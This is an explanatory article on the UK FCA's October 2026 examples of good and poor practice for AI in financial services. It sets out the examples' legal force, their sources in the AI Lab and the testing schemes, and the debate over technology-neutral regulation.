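# The UK Financial Conduct Authority's examples of good and poor practice for AI in financial services

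## What did the FCA publish, and which rules does it rest on?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of financial firms and markets in the United Kingdom. On 19 October 2026 it published a web page titled *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, with examples of what firms do well and badly when they use artificial intelligence. The FCA says the page is meant to support the "safe and responsible adoption" of AI in the sector. It drew the examples from its contact with the industry, its supervision of firms and its AI Lab, a programme in which firms try out AI systems with the regulator's help. It last modified the page on 1 December 2026.

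The FCA (2026) had promised a report on good and poor practice by the end of the year when it announced a second group of firms for one of the AI Lab's testing schemes earlier that year. On the day of publication, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave an accompanying speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), at a Bloomberg event.

According to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, which ran as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) describes the same content in more practical terms, as testing an AI system's results across different groups of customers, assigning responsibility, and preparing for disruption to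 services. EconoTimes also reports that the examples add no new requirements and that a firm stays responsible for AI services it buys from someone else. In the insurance trade press, O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) led with the risk of firms depending too heavily on their suppliers.

Each area rests on rules that predate the publication, because the FCA has chosen not to write rules specifically for AI. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the FCA expects firms to manage AI risks through the Consumer Duty, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, expectations on governance and controls, and operational resilience requirements. These closely match the publication's three areas. Latham & Watkins reports that firms have welcomed the absence of special AI rules but have struggled to work out how the existing ones apply in new and untested situations.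 The examples are meant to help with this, but they make little sense to a reader who does not know the existing rules.

The FCA has used this format before. In July 2026 it published a review of how firms design products under the Consumer Duty, with the same subtitle, "good practice and areas for improvement". CMS's *FCA Review* describes the survey of 38 firms behind that review. A similar review of how firms monitor their customers' outcomes followed on 27 July, and the FCA has also published one on operational resilience. Each of those reviews covers how firms follow one set of rules, whereas the AI publication covers one technology under several sets of rules, so a firm that wants the FCA's full view on, say, monitoring outcomes still has to read the other reviews.

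### The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority

The FCA began work in April 2013, when the government split up the previous regulator, the Financial Services Authority. Its statutory objectives are to protect consumers and the integrity of the financial system, and to promote competition in consumers' interests. Since 2023 it has also had a secondary objective of supporting the growth and international competitiveness of the UK economy, which helps to explain why it would want to encourage the adoption of AI. A business that wants to lend to consumers, advise on investments or sell insurance in the UK generally needs authorisation first, and must then follow the FCA's rules for as long as it trades. The FCA regulates banks, insurers, consumer credit firms, payment institutions, claims management companies and funeral plan providers, among others.

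The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms. It is mainly concerned with whether they are financially sound, such as whether a bank has enough capital to absorb its losses or an insurer can pay its policyholders. The FCA supervises how these same firms treat their customers and behave in markets, so a high street bank answers to both regulators. A mortgage broker answers only to the FCA, because the FCA also handles prudential supervision for the firms it regulates alone, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in its comparison of the bodies with a say over AI in finance.

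One faulty AI model could concern both the PRA and the FCA. For example, if a bank's model underestimated the risk of certain loans, the PRA would worry about the bank's losses, and the FCA would worry about the borrowers who had taken on debts they could not repay. The three areas in the FCA's October publication reflect the FCA's side of this division of responsibilities.

### The Consumer Duty

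The Consumer Duty is a set of FCA rules that took effect on 31 July 2023 for products then on sale, and a year later for older products that firms no longer sold. Its central rule is that a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Retail customers are, broadly, individuals and some small businesses, so the Duty mostly doesn't apply to firms that deal only with large institutions.

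Three cross-cutting obligations spell out what acting to deliver good outcomes involves. A firm must act in good faith towards its customers, which Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI* (2024) glosses as honesty and fair and open dealing. It must avoid causing them foreseeable harm. And it must enable and support them to pursue their own financial objectives. The rules then set requirements for four parts of the relationship between firm and customer, which the FCA calls the four outcomes:

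- Products and services: the firm designs each product for a defined group of customers, to meet the needs of that group, and sells it accordingly.
- Price and value: what the customer pays is reasonable compared with the benefits of the product.
- Consumer understanding: the firm communicates in a way that lets customers make timely and properly informed decisions.
- Consumer support: customers can get help when they need it, and can complain, switch or cancel without unreasonable obstacles.

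The Duty does not guarantee good outcomes for customers. A customer who understood the risks of an investment and lost money has no complaint under it merely because of the loss. The Duty holds a firm to the standard reasonably expected of a prudent firm in the same line of business, and there is much room to disagree about what a prudent firm does with a technology as new as AI.

Firms also have to check what happens to their customers. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) reports that the FCA treats this as a key part of the Duty, but accepts that a small firm can rely on a focused set of indicators if it can show how it finds and deals with harm. The rules require firms to look for differences between groups of customers, because a service that works well on average can still work badly for a particular group.

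The FCA singles out vulnerable customers, whom it defines as people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take due care. Its 2021 guidance lists four things that can make someone vulnerable: poor health, a life event such as bereavement or redundancy, a low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as weak literacy or digital skills. Vulnerability can therefore come and go. Someone who needed no special care when they took out a loan may need it six months later, and the firm may have nothing on file that shows this.

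### The Senior Managers and Certification Regime

The Consumer Duty applies to firms, while the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named senior people personally accountable for defined parts of a firm's business. The regime was introduced after the financial crisis, when a parliamentary commission on banking standards found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It started with banks in 2016, and by the end of 2019 it covered almost every firm authorised under the main financial services statute.

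A person needs a regulator's approval before taking up one of the most senior roles. The firm must also draw up a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, setting out which parts of the business that person answers for. This is meant to let the regulator identify who is responsible when something goes wrong, without having to reconstruct the firm's committee structure. The certification part of the regime covers less senior staff whose jobs could do significant harm to customers or markets. The regulator does not approve these staff individually, but their employer must make sure they are fit for the work.

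The FCA can act against a senior manager under the statutory duty of responsibility only if it proves that the firm broke a requirement, that the breach fell within the part of the business the manager was responsible for, and that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. Separate conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their area under effective control and, when they delegate, to choose a suitable person and oversee them. Most disputes are therefore about whether the manager acted reasonably, given what they knew, what they asked and how they responded to the answers.

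### Operational resilience

Operational resilience is a firm's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption to the services its customers and markets depend on. The FCA's detailed rules on it took effect in March 2022, and firms had until March 2025 to show that they could meet them. The rules cover fewer firms than the other two frameworks: banks, building societies, insurers, payment and e-money firms, exchanges, and the largest of the firms that only the FCA regulates. They do not cover a small broker, although it still has general duties to keep its systems under control.

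The rules assume that disruption will happen. A firm first identifies its important business services, which are services to clients that, if they failed, could cause clients intolerable harm or threaten the stability of the financial system or the orderly working of markets. Making payments from a current account is a typical example. The firm then sets an impact tolerance for each service, which is the maximum level of disruption it could tolerate. It must express this as a length of time, and can add other measures if they are useful. An impact tolerance is different from a target for restoring systems. A bank might aim to restore payments in two hours but set its tolerance at 24, because it judges that customers would start to suffer harm that is hard to put right after that long.

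The firm then maps the people, processes, technology, premises and information behind each service, including anything suppliers provide, and tests whether it could stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. According to FIN's *FCA reflects on operational resilience regime one year on*, the FCA cited disruptions in 2025 at cloud providers, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, as a reminder of why this matters. Many firms use AI through outside providers like these.

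### One chatbot under all three sets of rules

An invented case shows how the three sets of rules can apply to one system. A bank puts an AI chatbot in its app to answer questions from personal-loan borrowers, using a language model from an outside company. A borrower tells the chatbot that she has lost her job and cannot make Friday's payment. It replies politely and accurately with the amount due and the late fee, but does not mention that the bank can reduce or pause payments for people in difficulty, or pass her on to a member of staff.

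Although nothing in that reply is false, the Consumer Duty still gives the FCA several grounds for concern. Redundancy is a life event that can make a customer vulnerable, and the borrower told the bank about hers. It is foreseeable that someone in her position, told only about a late fee, will borrow elsewhere on worse terms. She also did not get the support she needed. A single bad answer would probably not settle whether the bank had broken the rules, because the standard is that of a prudent firm, and prudent firms make mistakes. Much would depend on whether the bank had tested the chatbot on borrowers in distress before launch, and whether it checked afterwards how such conversations ended. If it tracked only average satisfaction scores, it could have missed the problem for months.

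The stakes would be higher if the bank also used AI to decide who gets a loan. The law firm Bird & Bird similarly wrote in *The FCA publishes its expectations of UK financial services firms* (2024) that chatbots can help customers understand products, while bias in AI risk assessments might shut some people out of the market. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone concludes that firms need different controls for different uses of AI.

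Now suppose the chatbot has been giving answers like this for four months. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the FCA can ask which senior manager was responsible for that part of the business. That might be the head of retail lending or the executive in charge of technology, depending on how the bank has divided up its responsibilities. If the bank broke the rules, the manager's own position would depend on the steps they took. They would be in a strong position if they had asked for test results, seen that the chatbot handled hardship badly and delayed the launch until it improved, but not if they had approved it on the basis of the supplier's sales presentation.

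The operational resilience rules become relevant if the supplier has an outage and the chatbot stops answering. The chatbot itself is unlikely to count as an important business service, but arranging help with repayments might, if the bank judges that losing it could cause borrowers intolerable harm. The bank would then have to map and test the chatbot as one of the resources that support that service. If the call centre can take over during an outage, borrowers may only have to wait longer on the phone. But if the bank cut its call centre from 200 people to 60 once the chatbot was handling most enquiries, the queue could last longer than the bank's impact tolerance. Borrowers in trouble would have nobody to talk to, which is also a problem under the Consumer Duty. The senior manager who approved the cuts would have to show that they had asked what would happen when the chatbot went down.

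## Why did the FCA publish examples instead of rules, and what force do they have?

The FCA ruled out AI-specific rules well before it published its examples. It kept that position while firms, and then a committee of MPs, pressed it to explain how the existing rules apply to AI.

### How the FCA came to publish examples

The position dates from the AI Update, which the FCA published in April 2024 to list the rules and guidance that already covered AI. The FCA called itself a "technology-agnostic, principles-based and outcomes-focused regulator". This means its rules apply whatever tools a firm uses, they mostly set broad standards instead of detailed instructions, and the FCA judges a firm largely by what happens to its customers and markets. In September 2025 the FCA gathered its material on AI on a single web page and, according to Pinsent Masons' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises*,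 confirmed again that firms would not face special rules.

Firms told the FCA what they wanted at its AI Sprint in January 2025, where people from the industry and elsewhere discussed how AI might develop in finance. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* lists four themes from the discussions: regulatory clarity, consumer trust, cooperation between public bodies and private firms, and a safe space for testing. Regulatory clarity meant areas where the FCA could explain how existing rules apply to AI, a more modest request than new rules. The FCA acted on testing first, announcing a service for trying out AI models when it published the results of the Sprint. It published the examples 21 months after the Sprint.

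The FCA defended its approach in oral evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*, but did not persuade it. The committee is a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, criticised all three for a "wait-and-see" approach. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the MPs concluded that the authorities had done too little about the risks of AI, and that this could seriously harm consumers and the financial system. They recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what accountability and assurance it expects under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime when AI causes harm.

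The committee published the replies of the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April 2026. All three rejected the "wait-and-see" label, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). They said that existing frameworks already apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. The Treasury added that it supports safe adoption, but not adoption at any cost. It also agreed with the MPs that AI offers significant opportunities to consumers and the economy, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

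The FCA nevertheless promised firms more help after the committee's report. On 14 May 2026 it reopened the AI Input Zone, an online survey, to ask what "good" looks like in developing and using AI. In a blog post on 8 June, Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, wrote that the regulator was "not going to introduce new regulations for AI" and would share good and poor practice later in the year. The trade publication FOW (2026) reported the questions the FCA was discussing with firms: how they oversee AI systems, monitor outcomes, explain decisions made with AI, and treat customers fairly, particularly vulnerable ones. Henrike Mueller, who manages the FCA's AI strategy team, said the examples had to answer "the most urgent questions". The survey closed on 19 June, four months before the examples appeared. In July the Mills Review, the FCA's review of the long-term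 impact of AI on retail finance, again promised to publish them.

### What the committee asked for and what it got

The FCA published the examples ten weeks before the committee's deadline. They also met the request for practical material, at least in form, because examples of what firms do are more practical than another statement that the Consumer Duty applies to AI.

The committee asked how the existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and the FCA responded with examples on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers. The Duty is the broadest of these rules, but more specific ones require lenders to check whether a borrower can afford a loan and insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly. A lender that uses AI to estimate a borrower's spending would have to work out for itself how far an example about the Duty helps it follow the affordability rules.

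The committee's request about senior managers covered accountability, meaning who answers for harm that an AI system causes, and the level of assurance, meaning how much evidence a senior manager needs before relying on a system. The FCA's examples on governance and accountability address the first. For assurance, a manager might ask for the supplier's own test results, for tests by the firm's staff, or for a review by someone independent of both, and each costs more than the one before. An example can show what a manager at one firm did, but not that this was the minimum, so the committee did not get a definite answer on how much evidence is enough. Because the examples add no new requirements, the legal test is still whether the manager took reasonable steps.

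Making the examples "comprehensive" was always going to be difficult, because they come from practices the FCA happened to see. A firm with an unusual use of AI may find no example that resembles it. The FCA did go beyond this recommendation in one respect, by including operational resilience.

The committee also asked for "guidance", and lawyers have used that word for what the FCA delivered, as in the title of the Latham & Watkins briefing, LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). But guidance has a narrower legal meaning in UK financial regulation, and the October page does not obviously fit it.

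### The argument over technology-neutral rules

Supporters of the FCA's approach rely heavily on how fast AI changes. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a conference in June 2026 that "legislation will never keep up" (PYMNTS, *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law*, 2026). The published text of that speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), describes a regulator that would put more emphasis on competition, collaboration and awareness of risks across the whole system. Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, said in July that the principles-based approach had been critical to keeping pace, according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*.

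The history of the Consumer Duty gives this argument some support. The FCA first consulted on the Duty in May 2021, made the final rules in July 2022 and brought them into force a year later. If it had started on a rule about chatbots in early 2024 and taken as long, the rule would have taken effect in 2026. By then firms were already asking about AI agents, which act for customers as well as answering their questions.

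Rules specific to AI would also have to define AI. A lender might decide who gets a loan with a simple statistical formula from 2010 or a neural network from last year, and both could turn down the same applicant for the same bad reason. If a rule covered only AI, the applicant's protection would depend on which model the lender used, and the lender could avoid the rule by going back to the formula. The European Union has accepted this difficulty in exchange for more specific protection. Its AI Act classifies most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and imposes duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

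Some of the people who would have to follow new rules also think they are unnecessary. In CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee’s report on AI in financial services*, Matthew Connell of the Personal Finance Society, a professional body for financial advisers, welcomed the MPs' attention to the risks but argued that good governance and processes could address those risks without AI-specific regulation.

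But broad standards can discourage the AI adoption they are supposed to permit. In a joint blog in June 2025, the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reported that firms were worried about who is responsible when a supplier's AI tool makes automated decisions affecting customers. According to Ropes & Gray, uncertainty about this under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime had led some firms to hold back from using such tools.

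An outcomes-based standard can also take effect too late. A firm may not discover that a system treats one group of customers badly until the results come in, and an AI system can repeat a mistake across thousands of accounts before anyone complains. The Consumer Duty partly addresses this by requiring firms to avoid foreseeable harm rather than wait for complaints. But when the technology is new, it can be hard to agree on what a firm could have foreseen. The Duty's benchmark of a prudent firm in the same line of business also offers little help if the whole industry is inexperienced.

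Smaller firms probably face more of this uncertainty. A large bank can pay lawyers to work out how a broad standard applies to a new product, while a broker with six staff may avoid AI or use it without checking how the standard applies. The FCA seems to have recognised the problem. FOW reports that the regulator arranged events on the difficulties smaller firms have in adopting AI.

This evidence makes a good case for explaining the existing rules better, but a weaker one for writing separate rules for AI. The committee's recommendation on guidance concerned existing rules, so the MPs and the FCA were closer on this issue than the exchange over "wait-and-see" might suggest. Opinion about the FCA's direction has also shifted. In *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, Salem (2026) saw the Mills Review as a significant move away from a hands-off approach to AI agents that make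 financial decisions.

Firms disagreed about examples. In its response to the Mills Review, *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, the industry group TheCityUK reported that its members wanted targeted clarity on how the Duty and the senior managers regime apply to particular uses of AI, especially where long supply chains and unregulated technology companies are involved. Some members favoured non-binding examples based on scenarios. Others insisted that any further clarification should address clearly defined problems for which there is evidence.

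One risk is that firms will treat the examples as rules. A compliance officer who copies an example of good practice is unlikely to be questioned, but one who does something different has to explain why, perhaps years later and after something has gone wrong. Copying is therefore safer for the officer even when the alternative is better for customers. A small lender might set up an expensive AI committee modelled on a large bank's because the example described the bank's. Before the FCA published, Ropes & Gray predicted that its non-binding material would become an important reference point for firms' lawyers, boards and internal assurance teams. Copying would also undo some of the benefit of technology-neutral rules, because the examples reflect the AI systems firms were using in 2025 and 2026. However, the FCA can revise the examples on its website much faster than it can change its rules.

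### Rules, guidance and examples in law

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives the FCA the power to make rules, which bind the firms they apply to. Before making a rule, the FCA must normally publish a draft with a cost-benefit analysis, invite comments and consider them. The rules are in the FCA Handbook, which marks each provision with a letter, R for a rule. If a firm breaks a rule, the FCA can criticise it publicly, fine it, restrict its business or seek compensation for customers. Private individuals can sue for losses caused by breaches of many rules, but the FCA excluded the Consumer Duty from this right.

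A rule can be very broad and still bind firms. In 2011 the British Bankers' Association argued unsuccessfully in the High Court that the FCA's predecessor could not use its general principles to expect more of banks than its detailed rules on selling payment protection insurance did. This matters for AI because most of the relevant rules are broad, and a firm gains little by pointing out that none of them mentions machine learning.

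The Handbook marks guidance with the letter G, although the FCA also issues formal guidance in separate documents. Guidance explains what the FCA thinks a rule means or suggests a way to follow it. It does not bind firms, so ignoring it is not in itself a breach of a rule. Following it does offer some protection, because the FCA's stated policy is to treat a firm that follows guidance in the circumstances it was written for as having complied with the relevant part of the rule. The Act generally requires the FCA to consult before it gives guidance about its rules to a class of firms.

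The Handbook also contains evidential provisions, marked E. Breaking one is not punishable in itself, but the FCA can rely on the breach as tending to show that the firm broke a particular rule. Parliament gave the FCA this way to attach a presumption to a description of good conduct, but the FCA would have to use it deliberately, and publishing examples on a web page does not create such a presumption.

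Published examples usually count as informal supporting material, like speeches and letters to chief executives, but the FCA's Financial Crime Guide, which also consists largely of good and poor practice, is formal guidance. The AI examples appear to be supporting material, because the FCA files the page under "good and poor practice" and collected views beforehand through a survey, apparently without consulting on a draft. The FCA took a similar approach in September 2026 with a page on advanced AI and cyber resilience, which introduced no new rules, guidance or regulatory expectations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi firm frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026).

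| | Binding? | Must the FCA normally consult first? | What if a firm departs from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Yes | Yes | The firm has broken the rule and the FCA can act |
| Formal guidance on rules | No | Yes | No breach in itself; the firm must still meet the rule |
| Published example | No | No | No breach in itself; the firm must still meet the rule |

The committee asked for guidance and probably received something with less legal force. Firms got it sooner than a formal consultation would have allowed, but they could not object to the wording of the examples before the FCA published them.

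### How a supervisor can use an example

An example can matter without binding anyone. Suppose a motor insurer uses an AI tool to flag possibly fraudulent claims, and its staff delay payment on those claims while they investigate. An FCA supervisor knows that the October examples cover testing an AI system's results across customer groups, and asks whether the insurer has done this. The insurer replies that it has measured only the tool's overall accuracy.

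The insurer hasn't broken any rule by failing to match the example. But the Consumer Duty requires it to monitor outcomes for different groups, and the example will now prompt the supervisor to ask how it does so. The insurer might answer that its staff review a random sample of delayed claims every month and check whether customers with a disability or limited English appear too often. That could satisfy the rule as well as the method in the example, or better. If the insurer has no answer, the supervisor has found a possible breach of the Duty.

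Most such cases end without a penalty. The supervisor can ask the insurer to fix the problem by a set date, or require a report from an independent expert at the insurer's expense. In a serious case, the FCA can stop the insurer from using the tool until it has made changes, or open an enforcement investigation.

The FCA can also use examples in an investigation. Its former Enforcement Guide, replaced by a shorter one in June 2025, said that case studies of good and bad practice do not bind firms, set the minimum standard or create a presumption of a breach. But it said the FCA could use them to help show that a firm could reasonably have predicted that its conduct fell short, to judge how serious a breach was, or to answer a complaint that it was applying standards invented afterwards. A firm that mishandled AI in 2025 could reasonably argue that nobody had told it what good practice looked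 like. That argument will be much harder to make about conduct after 19 October 2026, at least on the subjects the examples cover.

Firms can also use the examples in their own defence. Under its policy on penalties, the FCA does not act against conduct that it considers in line with its guidance or supporting material as it stood when the conduct took place. The FCA modified the AI page on 1 December, so a firm that relied on it in November would be wise to keep a copy of the earlier version.

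The examples may also affect firms through customer complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, decides what is fair and reasonable in each case. Under its rules, it must take account of the law, the regulator's rules and guidance and, where appropriate, what it considers to have been good industry practice at the time. A customer could therefore cite an FCA example of good practice in a complaint about an AI system, even though the customer could not sue the firm for breaching the Duty. In 2025 the Treasury proposed narrowing the ombudsman's test so that a firm that had followed the FCA's rules would normally count as having acted fairly.

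### Predictions of tougher enforcement

Lawyers expect the FCA to use the examples. The Latham & Watkins briefing in LawFuel predicts closer scrutiny of how firms use AI. It advises firms to compare each use with the good and poor practices and to prepare evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports a stronger warning from lawyers that the FCA is ready to act, through supervision and enforcement, on failings it has detected at more than 200 companies.

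These forecasts come from people who sell compliance advice and benefit when firms take the threat seriously. They also deal regularly with the FCA's staff and may be the first to notice a change in the questions supervisors ask. Supervisors will probably ask more questions, because the FCA has spent months collecting views on good practice and now has something to compare firms with. A wave of fines is much less certain, because an example of poor practice does not prove that the firm behind it broke a rule, and firms will be able to correct many of the weaknesses the FCA finds.

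The FCA does not appear to have publicly fined any firm for misusing AI so far. That is weak evidence about its intentions, because enforcement is slow. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts, some for weeks. The FCA and the PRA fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022, more than four and a half years later. In April 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised its supplier properly. Neither case involved AI, but they show that the regulators will penalise both a firm and an individual for a technology failure under general rules. If an AI system harmed customers in 2026, a comparable case might not finish before 2030.

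In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought early AI-related cases, fining two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. It relied on existing rules against misleading statements. It is easier to prove that a firm broke such rules than that it tested a working system too little.

### The "agentic regulator"

The FCA also plans to change how it supervises firms. On the day it published the examples, Jessica Rusu said in her speech that the FCA was becoming an "agentic regulator". Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* explains that the FCA would use AI to automate more of its supervision, analyse what firms are doing and intervene more quickly when it finds possible problems. Rusu presented this as part of implementing the Mills Review, which made seven recommendations, including that the FCA build a supervisory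 model around AI agents.

Rathi had raised the idea in June, when he spoke of exploring agentic AI as a "first responder". He described a more limited role in a draft speech for the City of London's annual dinner on 22 October. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), the FCA was considering AI agents that would help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while human specialists would still make the difficult judgments.

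How the FCA divides supervision between software and staff affects the force of the examples. The FCA already receives regular data from firms, including complaints figures, and software could compare thousands of firms in the time a supervisor now spends on a few. It could easily flag every firm that reports no testing across customer groups, but it would have more trouble recognising that the motor insurer's monthly sample serves the same purpose. If staff treated such flags as findings, firms would have a strong reason to follow the examples exactly, whatever their legal status. The examples would keep the limited force that the law gives them if staff responded to a flag by asking the insurer what it does instead.

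## Where do the examples come from?

The FCA says its examples come from industry engagement, supervision and its AI Lab. These sources differ in how much the FCA can check itself and in which firms it hears from. The Lab's contribution includes lessons from two of its services, the Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing.

### Why the FCA works from examples

Many firms know AI better than the FCA does, so the FCA has to learn from them. Alex Smith of the FCA said that asking firms what works and where they struggle would help the regulator build "an evidence-led view of AI in financial services" (FOW, 2026). In an April 2026 speech, Jessica Rusu said the FCA would also use what it learned in the AI Lab (CMS, *FCA*, 2026).

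Firms and their advisers had also asked for examples. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (FS25/5, 2025) records repeated calls for anonymised case studies. One respondent wrote that "firms are often more convinced by peer examples than theoretical advice". Others said they lacked guidance on how to measure principles such as fairness and robustness in a working system.

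### Industry engagement and supervision

Industry engagement includes events, meetings and surveys. Participants at the AI Sprint thought senior staff would be more willing to approve new uses of AI if they felt able to trust it, according to the FCA's *AI Sprint summary*. The FCA aimed one round of its AI Input Zone survey, which closed in January 2026, at firms with fewer than about 100 employees.

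These exchanges are good for finding out what firms are planning and which rules confuse them, but much less reliable for finding out what firms actually do. For example, a compliance manager at a workshop may tell the FCA that the firm tests its chatbot every month, but nobody there will ask for the test results. Firms that have had an embarrassing failure also have little reason to come forward.

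As a supervisor, the FCA has legal powers to demand documents and information from the firms it regulates, and its principles require those firms to be open with it. It can therefore compare a firm's policy with its complaints files, or with the papers the firm's board saw before approving a system. Supervision is probably the best of the three sources for examples of poor practice, because firms can't opt out of it.

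But supervisors tend to look where they expect trouble, so their files may make the industry seem worse than it is. Some supervisory work also relies on firms' own accounts. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), the FCA's September review of advanced AI models and cyber threats summarised observations that firms had reported. Examples from such a review need more caution than those from a supervisor who has read a firm's files.

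### The Supercharged Sandbox

The FCA launched the AI Lab in 2024 as part of its services for innovative firms. The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms still exploring what AI could do for them. It extends the FCA's existing Digital Sandbox, an online environment where firms can develop products using data that does not expose real customers. Much of that data is synthetic, meaning a computer generated it to imitate patterns in real records.

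The FCA said when it announced the service in June 2025 that any financial services firm wanting to experiment with AI could apply. RegTech Analyst's *How the FCA's 2026 rules affect AI and communications* describes the service as aimed at smaller market participants. The FCA's *AI Lab* page lists 23 participants in the first group. Most are small technology companies, which broadly fits that description, but the group also includes Virgin Money, Shawbrook, the Principality building society and the asset manager Impax.

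A partnership with the American chipmaker Nvidia gives participants more computing power, better datasets and more advanced software tools than the Digital Sandbox offered. This matters most to small firms, which may have a good idea for a model but may not be able to afford to train or run it. The AI Lab page gives no fixed length for a firm's access. The FCA planned to start work in October 2025 and held a showcase of live demonstrations on 28 and 29 January 2026, so the first group probably had three or four months to prepare its demonstrations. A second intake was on the way by April.

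The firms produced early proofs of concept, small versions of a product that test whether an idea can work. The FCA divided the firms into two groups, with 11 working on retail products and consumer insight and 12 on compliance and wholesale markets. Napier AI's established business is software for detecting money laundering, and FinregE's is software for keeping up with regulation, which suggests the kind of work involved. The FCA does not appear to have published what each firm built or whether any of the prototypes went on sale.

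The FCA can learn from the Sandbox which problems firms want AI to solve and where prototypes fail technically. It can learn little about how customers would be treated, because no customer depends on the result. For example, a tool that spots signs of financial difficulty in bank transactions might find nearly every case in synthetic records, because whoever generated the records decided what difficulty looks like. It might miss cases among real customers, who sometimes hide debts, share accounts or get paid in cash.

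### AI Live Testing

AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use a system in real markets. The FCA proposed it in April 2025 and took applications for the first group from 9 July to 15 September. It planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, with the first starting in October 2025. It said it might take more if the range of proposed uses justified it.

Each firm gets support from the FCA's regulatory staff and from Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. According to the FCA, the support covers evaluating a system, monitoring it once it is live, governing it and managing its risks. Firms in the second group applied between 19 January and 2 March 2026 and were due to hear by mid-March whether they had been accepted.

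| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Start of testing | October 2025 (planned) | April 2026 |
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS |
| Uses of AI | Debt resolution, financial advice, customer engagement, complaints handling, help with spending and saving decisions | Targeted support for investments, credit score insights, payments by AI agents, detecting money laundering, checking customers' identities |

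The two groups have 15 places but only 14 businesses, because Scottish Widows, the pensions and investment arm of Lloyds, is in both. The first group worked mostly on retail services. The second also covers systems that firms sell to other businesses, and a wider range of technology. Some of its members are testing small language models, and others are testing neurosymbolic AI, which combines a model that learns from data with explicit logical rules.

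Live Testing can reveal things that the Sandbox cannot, such as how a system handles messy data, old software and customers who phrase questions in unexpected ways. The FCA can also see how a firm responds when the system goes wrong, which helps it write examples about governance. However, a firm will probably take more care than usual when its regulator and a specialist tester are watching the launch. The examples may describe what firms can do with help, and a lender with no specialist staff could find them hard to match.

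The FCA promised to publish an evaluation report after a process of about 12 months. Counting from October 2025, that would have meant autumn 2026. But the second group was due to continue testing until the end of the year, and in April the FCA said it would publish the report in the first quarter of 2027. The report has not appeared, and is not late by that timetable. The second group still had weeks or months of testing left when the FCA published its examples in October, so any lessons from that group's work were provisional.

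### What respondents said about testing AI

The FCA received 67 responses to its proposal for Live Testing. Only 15 came from firms it regulates, including banks, insurers and wealth managers. The other 52 came from consultancies, AI companies, universities, trade associations, civil society groups and others. Some of these organisations sell the testing and governance services that the responses called for. Advai was one of the respondents. FS25/5 summarises these opinions and does not set out FCA policy. It mostly says that "some" or "many" respondents supported a view, without giving numbers.

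Respondents often worried about explainability, the ability to say why a model produced a particular result. They said that without it, a firm struggles to verify or audit decisions, and the people who are supposed to oversee the system become reluctant to use it. Some argued that consistently good results in live tests might give enough assurance even when nobody can trace the system's reasoning step by step.

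This argument is reasonable for some uses. A bank can judge a tool that sorts complaints by checking whether the complaints reach the right team. The argument is weaker for a refused loan, because the applicant may want to know the reason and a good overall record can hide a bad reason that affects only a few people. Some respondents suggested requiring more explanation for riskier uses, which seems better than one standard for everything.

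On validation, which means checking that a model does its job, almost all respondents pointed out that AI systems can give different results from identical inputs. One successful test therefore proves little. Respondents also asked how accurate a model has to be, for example 90% or 95%. A system that sorts 10,000 complaints a month would make 1,000 mistakes at 90% and 500 at 95%. Whether 500 is acceptable depends on the consequences. A customer whose complaint reaches the wrong team may wait an extra day, while one whose complaint the system closes by mistake may never get an answer.

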